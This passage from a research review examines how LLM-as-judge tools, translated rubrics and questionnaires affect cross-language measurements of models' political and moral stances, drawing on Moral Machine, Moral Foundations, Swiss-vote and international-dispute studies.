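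Using a separate classifier for each language also makes scores harder to compare, because each classifier learns its own annotators' standards. *Cloaked Classifiers* (2024) describes a dataset of radical texts in English, French and Arabic. A different annotator for each language rated how strongly the texts called for action, on five levels from "negative" to "very high". The English texts came from forums and platforms where radical groups promote themselves, the French texts came mainly from social-media comments, and the Arabic texts were mostly religious texts about jihadism. Even if a classifier reproduced each annotator's labels perfectly, "very high" in French might mean something different from "very high" in English.

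There are few tests of this kind for political stance or extremism, especially in low-resource languages. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024), on detecting radical content online, reports no known large multilingual work in that field. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' coded vocabulary, also notes that the available datasets cover few languages and ideologies.

*Read Between the Lines* (2025) tested language models on political news in Bangla. Most of the models recognised articles critical of the government, but they struggled with neutral ones and tended to read ambiguous articles as pro-government. A scoring tool that mistook neutral texts for partisan ones would make a moderate model look more political in Bangla.

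Nadeem and colleagues also had models write headlines about 11 sensitive topics in five Pakistani languages. People annotated a random 20% of the output, with a reported kappa of about 0.98. They judged, among other things, whether the language was correct. High agreement on such a check suggests that the text is of good quality, but it doesn't measure the sensitivity or specificity of a tool that scores the text's politics.

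### Multilingual judge models

A judge model needs no labelled examples, and researchers can use the same one for every language, but it may not apply the same standard in each. Even in English, Aldahoul and colleagues' three judges agreed only moderately on the political slant of replies.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judge models in 25 languages on question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue, but not on political tasks. They gave each judge matching correct answers in different languages and treated each language as a separate rater. The average Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was about 0.3. Agreement was especially poor in low-resource languages. On mathematics, one judge's Telugu and English verdicts had a kappa of 0.002, about what chance would produce. The paper attributes this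 figure to Llama 3.3 70B but lists only GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse as judges in that comparison.

Some of the low kappa values may be misleading, because every answer was correct and a good judge should accept nearly all of them. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 3% of the answers in each of two languages, and its errors in one are unrelated to its errors in the other. The verdicts will match 94% of the time, but random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would match just as often, so kappa is 0. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers on one question-answering task, yet its kappa was only 0.14. This explanation is less likely for mathematics, where the judges' average acceptance rates were between 56% and 85%.

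Judges agreed with themselves more often when they answered yes or no than when they graded from 1 to 5. Extremity is usually a matter of degree, so judges are likely to score it less consistently than they answer yes-or-no questions. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency, although asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32.

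Newer judges are much more consistent across languages on factual questions. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) had three models decide whether answers to multiple-choice questions were right. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, averaged over 22 languages. Jev, a cheaper model that outputs probabilities instead of text, averaged 93.4%, and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 85.7%. Jev matched its English verdicts 77.5% of the time in Yoruba but 96.8% of the time in Albanian, although the benchmark counts both languages as low-resource.

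The cheaper judges erred in opposite directions. In low-resource languages, Jev accepted many wrong answers that it had rejected in English. These were 8.25% of all answers, or about one in six of the wrong ones, since half of the answers were wrong. Most of Qwen's new errors were correct answers that it rejected. If two judges of political extremity differed in the same way, one could score a low-resource language as more extreme than English and the other could score it as milder, even with identical texts.

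GPT-6.1 is consistent on facts but may not be on matters of degree. When the three models graded the quality of replies on five levels in 47 language varieties, each model's grades had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found fairly high agreement on visible features, such as whether a reply refused a violent request, and weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. Judging whether a text takes a political side is closer to spotting a refusal, while judging how extreme it is for its country also requires cultural knowledge.

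Small judge models can fail at simpler tasks. In *BabelJudge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was asked to pick the better of two Swahili replies, and it picked the same reply in both orders only 48% of the time.

But judges don't always get worse outside English. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how models respond to requests that could shift power. Two judges gave the same label to 94.8% of the replies in English and 93.8% in seven other languages, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.79. One judge counted 16.0% of the English replies and 19.8% of the others as refusals, while the second counted 12.0% and 15.6%. They disagreed about how common refusals were, but both found the rate about 4 points higher outside English. Even so, two judges can share an error, and the benchmark's human labels cover only 60 English conversations.

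Human checks are often missing. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned language models as judges, but only 33 that used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of the 33, 19 included at least one low-resource language, and in eight, at least half of the languages were low-resource. The 19 fell to 13 under a stricter definition that excludes languages such as Indonesian and Thai. No paper covered an indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific Islands.

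Twenty-three of the papers compared their judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where they used it. One study built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no such comparison, and three of those judged texts in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Fifteen used judges from a single model family, so their results don't show whether another family would have scored the texts differently.

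### Translating the rubric

Translating a judge's rubric, meaning its written instructions and category definitions, can move the boundary between categories, much as translating answer labels does. German officials, for example, distinguish *radikal*, which can describe far-reaching but lawful aims, from *extremistisch*, which implies opposition to the constitutional order. Translating "extreme" as *extremistisch* would exclude many texts that the English rubric includes. Keeping the rubric in English avoids this, but the judge then has to apply English definitions, and perhaps American examples, to a German text.

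In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) compared Korean and English rubrics on the same dialogues. They wrote 12 rules for a person giving emotional support, each in four forms, including a plain statement and a negated one with the same meaning. Six inexpensive judge models from three companies applied the rules. Agreement between judges from different companies averaged a kappa of 0.687 with the Korean rubrics and 0.745 with the English ones.

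Most of the errors came from complicated sentences. On short test dialogues, the kappa for negated rules was 0.51 in Korean and 0.78 in English, compared with 0.83 and 0.89 for plain rules. One Korean rule was, in effect, that the counsellor must not finish without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but then marked the rule as broken. Someone reading the judge's explanation would miss such an error unless they also checked it against the rule. A political rubric with a line such as "do not mark a text as extreme unless it rejects compromise" carries the same risk.

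The experiment measures only whether judges agree, because Han and Kim used no human labels. Claude wrote all the rules and test dialogues, but the gap between Korean and English remained when Han and Kim excluded the Claude judges.

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, did have reference scores. They trained judges to grade Spanish and Basque answers, either with everything translated or with the rubric and instructions left in English. English rubrics gave grades closer to the reference scores. When tested with English rubrics, judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material. But GPT-4o wrote the original English rubrics and then produced answers to match each score, so the reference scores don't show how a Basque reader would grade the answers.

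The language of the instructions hardly affected Jev's accuracy on factual answers. Liu and colleagues measured 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones.

Other results favour translating the judge's rubrics or instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used HealthBench, a set of medical questions with English rubrics. In exploratory checks, English replies to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish replies, and translating the rubrics raised the Spanish replies' average grade. The paper also cites Hisada and colleagues' finding that English rubrics can penalise suitable answers in Japanese. In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) used judges to check whether programming work met its requirements. In Hindi, the share judged satisfactory fell from 42.8% to 23.2% when they localised only part of the material.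 They conclude that translating the judge's instructions can be decisive.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because several concern different things. Judges can agree closely while all of them grade Spanish too low. English rubrics may be a sensible default for consistency, but they don't guarantee that a score means the same thing in two languages. A study of political extremity should score some texts with both versions of the rubric and report how much the average changes. If it changes by as much as the gap between languages, the gap may come from the rubric.

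### Correcting the score with native speakers' labels

If researchers know a tool's sensitivity and specificity in a language, they can rearrange the earlier formula to estimate the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For language C in the first table, this gives (0.185 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.035 ÷ 0.35, or 10%. The same calculation gives 10% for A and B.

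Researchers have to measure the error rates separately in each language. If they used the rates from A to correct all three languages, they would get 5.4% for B and 17.8% for C, even though the true share is 10% in both. They should also measure the rates on texts similar to the ones being scored. A tool that catches open calls for violence may miss a politely worded essay with the same aims, so its sensitivity on social-media posts is a poor guide to its sensitivity on a chatbot's essays.

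Measuring the rates requires native speakers to label a random sample of the model's texts without seeing the tool's labels. A few hundred texts may not be enough. If they label 500 texts in language C and find that 50 are extreme, the 95% margin of error on the specificity is about 3 points either way. That error alone could put the corrected share anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

There is a better way to use the same labels. Researchers can work out what share of the flagged texts and what share of the unflagged texts are extreme, then weight these by how many texts the tool flagged:

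true share = flagged share × extreme share among flagged + unflagged share × extreme share among unflagged

In language C, the tool flags 18.5% of the texts. About 27% of those are extreme, as are about 6% of the rest, so the overall share is again 10%. If the tool has scored a very large number of texts, combining its flags with labels for 500 randomly chosen texts would estimate this share to within about 2.5 points. The labels alone would give a margin of about 2.6 points, so the tool adds almost nothing in C. In A, where it works well, it would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points.

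Comparing many languages makes chance differences more likely. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if researchers test a tool on 100 cases in each of ten languages, and its true error rate is 10% in all of them, the best and worst languages will appear to differ by about 9 points on average. They recommend about 200 cases per language to detect a language whose error rate is 10 points higher than the others, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. To measure sensitivity, researchers need all of these cases to be extreme texts, which are rare in a random sample.

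Native speakers don't all apply the same standards either. In the French version of Multilingual HateCheck, annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless statements in Sabadin and colleagues' selection hateful. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared pairs of model replies in seven languages and called the two replies equally natural in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. The replies differed between languages, but such a wide gap suggests that the annotators also used different standards.

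Correcting each language with its own annotators can remove the tool's errors but leave differences between the annotators. If French annotators call a text extreme and Hindi annotators call a faithful translation of it moderate, a correction formula cannot show which group is right. To check for such differences, researchers could have bilingual people label the same texts in both languages, with a shared set of examples for each category. Several people should label each text, and the study should report how often they disagree.

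## Whether the differences follow the views of each language's speakers

A gap in scores between languages that isn't due to wording, answering habits or faulty grading may still have either of two causes. The model may have learned the opinions of the people who write in each language and answer accordingly. Or it may handle some languages worse than others, in which case the gap has little to do with anyone's opinions. Researchers can try to tell which cause applies by comparing the model's answers with those of each language's speakers.

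Most of the political studies described so far include no answers from speakers of each language. Research on moral judgement has more of these answers, because psychologists have given people in many countries the same dilemmas and questionnaires.

### What a match would show

Suppose French speakers average −1 on a left–right scale and Persian speakers average +1. These figures and the two models in the table are invented.

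| | French | Persian | Gap between languages | Distance from the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | −1 | +1 | 2 | |
| Model A | −4 | −2 | 2 | 3 in each language |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 in each language |

Model A's answers change between languages by exactly as much as the speakers' answers do, but are 3 points to the left of both groups. Model B gives the same answers in both languages and is closer to both groups. Someone who measured only the distance from the speakers would prefer B, although only A adapts. A test for adaptation has to check whether the model's answers change between languages in the same direction as the speakers' answers. It also needs many questions, because a single change has an even chance of being in the same direction by luck.

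Random errors pull a score towards the centre, which can look like adaptation to the views of a language's speakers. If Persian speakers are more conservative than English speakers, a left-leaning model that misreads much of the Persian questionnaire moves towards Persian speakers' views by accident. Researchers can distinguish the two by looking at individual questions where Persian speakers are further left than English speakers. On these, adaptation should move the model's answers left, while random errors should still move them towards the centre.

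A match between the model's scores and those of each language's speakers would not make the scores comparable across languages. If the Persian translation of the questionnaire adds a point to everyone's score, including the model's, the model will seem to follow Persian speakers' views even though the translation raised both scores.

### Self-driving cars in 107 languages

The largest collection of human answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. People from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. Two teams gave these dilemmas to language models in 2024. Those models are now old, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models answered.

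Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 short English dilemmas, used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages, and tested 19 models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They calculated how often each model spared people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over people of low status. They then compared these six shares with the choices of people in the countries where each language is spoken:

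misalignment = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²)

Each *d* is the difference between the model's share and the human share, from 0 to 1, so the largest possible misalignment across the six contrasts is √6, or about 2.45. A model that differed from people by about 24.5 percentage points on every contrast would score 0.6. Only three models averaged below 0.6, all from the Llama 3 family.

GPT-4o-mini's choices were the furthest from people's, mainly because it chose the same way almost every time. For example, it always saved people over pets. But the measure compares a single respondent with a whole group. If 80% of people would spare the younger group, a model that always does so is 20 points away from them, even though it agrees with the majority. The same problem arises when researchers call a model politically extreme because it answers more uniformly than an electorate.

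For most models, misalignment had no clear relation to the number of people who speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish, but 0.58 in English and 0.54 in Arabic. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against "language inequality". However, the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of training text. Hindi, for example, has hundreds of millions of speakers but much less text online than German.

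Similar distances also don't show that the models adapted, as Model B illustrates. The models' preferences varied between languages, but not along obvious cultural lines. When the researchers grouped the languages by Llama 3.1 70B's answers, English was in the same group as Finnish and Chinese, while Georgian, Filipino and Maltese were in a group where the answers gave more weight to animals. Languages also match countries only roughly, and one Spanish translation represented both Spain and Mexico.

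Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, used the Moral Machine website's own translations in ten languages, so the models received the same descriptions as the website's visitors. They generated 6,500 dilemmas with the website's code and gave them to 12 models. They dropped five models that refused or ignored the instructions too often, and three more chose more or less at random. The other four models' preferences changed with the language, but not in the way speakers' preferences do. People's answers on the Moral Machine fall into Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries, and no model reproduced these groups. The test was weakest for the Southern group because only Spanish represented it.

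Closeness to the human results is weak evidence that a model follows the speakers' views, because models that chose at random came almost as close as the best model. Gemini 1.0 Pro had the lowest average error, 0.30, and the three models that chose at random had errors of 0.32 to 0.34. Llama 3 70B did far worse than chance, at 0.67. It more often chose to save pets than people, and smaller groups than larger ones.

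Yet Llama 3 70B was one of the three models closest to people in Jin and colleagues' study. The two studies asked the question differently, which may explain the reversal. Jin and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about whom the car "should save". Vida and colleagues described two outcomes, each naming the group the car would hit, and told the model to choose one. If the model answered with the group to save, it would have chosen the outcome in which the car hit that group. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but the reversal shows that an apparent disagreement between a model and a population can depend on how the question is asked.

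Uneven processing also showed directly in the share of sessions discarded. Vida and colleagues had to discard 38% of the Arabic sessions and 30% of the Korean ones because of blocked prompts or unusable answers, but only 1% of the English ones.

### Moral reasoning and moral values

In the Defining Issues Test, a person resolves a dilemma and then ranks the four most important of 12 considerations. A choice counts toward the main score only if it appeals to an abstract principle such as justice, rather than to social rules or personal interest. The first choice is worth 40 points, the second 30, the third 20 and the fourth 10, so someone whose first and third choices appeal to abstract principles scores 60.

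In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave nine such dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 in up to six languages. Scores were clearly lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. ChatGPT averaged 48.1 in English, 45.3 in Chinese and 25.6 in Hindi, where it did no better than choosing at random. GPT-4's scores varied much less, and its lowest, in Hindi, was above 40.

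ChatGPT's result in Hindi looks like poor processing, since a model that had adopted Hindi speakers' values should still choose some considerations more often than chance. But in general the score can't distinguish poor processing from different values, because a model that learned from a language's speakers to care more about duty and custom would also get a lower score.

The models also resolved the dilemmas differently in different languages. GPT-4's decisions in Spanish were close to its decisions in English, and its decisions in Russian were the furthest from them. Khandelwal and colleagues speculate that this reflects the speakers' values, because a map of cultures based on the World Values Survey places Russia far from English-speaking countries and Spain nearer to them. The map fits only some of the results, since it places Russia and China close together, but all three models decided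 quite differently in Russian and Chinese. The researchers did not compare the models' decisions with answers from speakers of these languages.

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) compared four models with human respondents on the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 items on six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. She ran its official translations 100 times in each of eight languages and used 100 human respondents in each of six. The models' answers were closest to people's in English and further away in Arabic and Japanese. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were generally closer than Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo.

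Aksoy also divided the languages into a Western group (English, French, Spanish and, more questionably, Russian) and a non-Western group (Arabic, Persian, Japanese and Chinese). All four models rated loyalty and purity higher in the Western languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5's loyalty score was 3.81 in the Western group and 3.24 in the non-Western group. This pattern is hard to explain as the models adapting to speakers' views, because earlier research associates concern for loyalty and purity with several of the non-Western cultures.

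The way the models use the answer scale could explain part of the pattern. Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo scored lower on all six concerns in the non-Western languages, by about 0.45 points on average. This may reflect weaker concern across all six, but it may equally reflect a tendency to choose lower numbers in those languages or differences in how strongly the translated options are worded. Aksoy notes that the questionnaire has passed tests of measurement invariance, but those tests used human respondents.

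### Different judgements, similar reasoning

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined both the judgements models make and how they reach them. The study tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, including more recent systems from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One of its four sets of dilemmas, UniMoral, has judgements collected separately from speakers of each language. The table gives F1 scores for how well the models' choices matched the speakers' majority choice.

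| Language | Match with its speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation can't explain these differences, because the dilemmas and judgements exist natively in every language. If the models had adapted equally well to each group of speakers, the scores should have been closer. But a majority choice is harder to predict when speakers are divided, so some of the gap could come from less agreement among the people who answered in Hindi.

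The models' explanations differed less across languages than their decisions did. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label the ethical theories in explanations written by Qwen 3.5 27B. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common theory in five languages, with 38% to 56% of the total. In Hindi, the most common was deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, with 38%. The stages of the reasoning, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle, were broadly the same in every language.

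This evidence is narrower than the evidence on judgements. It comes from one model, and a single expert checked only 40 of the labelled texts, in English and Hindi. The model's written explanations may also not describe how it reached its decisions. Still, the result fits a model that applies similar considerations in all six languages but weighs or processes them differently depending on the language. Such a model could get different political scores in two languages without having two political outlooks.

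Farid and colleagues then tested whether the speakers' values predicted the models' choices, using the moral profiles of the people who had judged each dilemma. They tested five moral concerns in six languages, and only four of the 30 possible links were statistically significant. None were in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and greater concern for fairness predicted opposite choices in English and Spanish. The correspondence with local values is therefore very weak, since chance alone would produce one or two significant links in 30 tests at the usual 5% threshold.

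A model can learn from text in a language and still make different moral judgements from that language's speakers. Farid and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo 2 32B for documents that share phrases with its answers. About 89% of the traceable web documents for Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85% of those for Spanish answers were in Spanish. Only about 3% of the words in English answers repeated training text exactly, and the shares in the other languages were similarly low. Shared phrases don't show that a document caused a judgement, but they suggest that learning from text in a language isn't enough to make a model judge as that language's speakers do.

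### Swiss voters

Switzerland offers a rare political test, because German-speaking and French-speaking citizens vote on the same proposals and often disagree, particularly on Europe, welfare and the army. For each of the 48 national votes in his study, Barmettler compared how differently German- and French-speaking cantons had voted, leaving out bilingual cantons, with how differently the models answered in the two languages. If the models reflected the speakers' views, their answers should have differed most on the proposals where the two language groups had differed most.

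The differences did not follow the views of each language's speakers. The rank correlation between the two gaps was −0.23, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.11), and no single model showed a significant link either. Barmettler concludes that the differences come from how the models process each language.

With only 48 votes, the test had about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 in either direction. But a rough 95% interval around the observed negative correlation runs from about −0.5 to +0.1, which fits poorly with the clear positive correlation that adaptation should produce.

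The larger problem is that the models could answer only yes or no. Suppose a proposal wins 70% of the vote in French-speaking cantons and 52% in German-speaking ones. A model that followed the majority in each region would answer yes in both languages, so its gap would be zero even though the voters differed by 18 points. The most consistent models also had almost no gaps to compare. GPT-5.4, for example, gave the same answer in German and French on all but one vote.

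A model could also have learned from French speakers outside Switzerland, who presumably wrote most of the French text available for training. Even if it absorbed their opinions perfectly, it might not resemble voters in Geneva. The Swiss result is therefore stronger evidence against adaptation to local voters than against any influence from French speakers in general.

### Siding with the country whose language is used

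*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in international disputes. The study asked nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, about 24 political issues, 18 of them also in the languages of the countries involved. When the two sides of a dispute spoke different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. Switching the language changed the answers more than adding an opposing argument, presenting both sides' arguments or reversing the question.

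The tendency has exceptions. No method changed the models' positions on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of the Palestinians. A model's developer also seems to matter. Even in English, DeepSeek sided with China on all five questions about Chinese policy, while most of the other models opposed China on most of them.

Translation may have contributed to the shifts. Alali and colleagues used machine translation, and one of their published translations changes the question. The English asks which side is "justified" in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Ukrainian version keeps this meaning, but the Russian one asks roughly which side "came out" or "took action" in the conflict. A model that answers "Russia" to the Russian question hasn't necessarily taken Russia's side. The researchers wrote three versions of every question, so one bad translation didn't necessarily decide a result,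 but this example is a reason to check the other translations.

The study also has no data on what speakers think. A model that sides with Russia when answering in Russian doesn't necessarily share the views of Russian speakers, many of whom live in other countries, including Ukraine. Its answers may be closer to the Russian government's position. Waight and colleagues' work on state media suggests this could happen because models learn from published text, which can differ from what a language's speakers believe. They found that models favour governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

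The Swiss and international results may differ partly because they concern different kinds of issues. In a dispute between two countries, most of the text in each language may take the same side, so a model can easily learn to associate the language with a position. On a Swiss pension reform, the text in each language contains arguments for both sides, and the two groups of voters may differ by only a few percentage points. Alali and colleagues and Barmettler may both be right about the issues they studied, but neither result supports a general rule that a model shares the politics of the people who speak the prompt language.

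### One answer everywhere or local opinion

Even if researchers could establish that a model adapts to the views of each language's speakers, they might disagree about whether it should. Vida and colleagues describe the tradeoff without taking a side. A model that gives the same answers in every language is more predictable and may earn more trust, but it ignores real differences between cultures. Varying the answers may reflect some of those differences, but it can also reinforce users' existing biases.

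Barmettler argues for consistent answers across languages on democratic grounds. Swiss citizens vote on the same proposals, and he sees a risk when a citizen can get different answers by asking in another national language. The argument is strongest where people share a government, since two voters are treated unequally if they get different advice about the same law only because one of them wrote in Italian.

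A model that gives the same answer in every language isn't necessarily neutral, because that answer may come mainly from English text, which makes up most training data. Farid and colleagues found that models' answers matched speakers' views most closely in English, so using the English answers in every language could impose English speakers' views on speakers of other languages. They call for training that connects language and culture to the values a model applies, but add that a position isn't correct just because it matches a community's values.

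Jin and colleagues similarly point out that their human data show what people chose, not what a car ought to do. Some of the choices are between an executive and a homeless person, and a model that reflected local opinion would favour the executive wherever most people do. Speakers of a language also disagree among themselves, so a model that adopted the majority view would treat the other speakers as though they shared it.

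Even if a developer wants local answers, the prompt's language is a poor way to choose them, because a Spanish prompt could come from Madrid, Mexico City or Miami. If a model is meant to adapt to its users, the country they name should affect its answers more than the language they write in. But Helwe and colleagues found that the prompt language usually moved answers on the Political Compass Test more than an assigned nationality did.

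The best policy probably depends on the question. Whether a law bans something is a matter of fact, and the answer should be the same in every language. When a user asks what people in a country think, the answer should vary by country but not by the language of the question. The dispute is about questions that ask for the model's own opinion. For these, a model could explain the main positions and who holds them, using local examples where they help, but not adopt the majority's view as its own. That would keep much of the benefit of local knowledge without assuming that people who share a language share their politics.

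The choice between these aims also determines what counts as extreme. Suppose a model scores −2 in two languages whose speakers average −1 and +2. The model is consistent, but it is 1 point from the average speaker of the first language and 4 points from the average speaker of the second, so someone who wants local answers would object to it. A model that scored −1 and +2 would match both averages, but someone who wants one answer everywhere would object to the 3-point change in its position.
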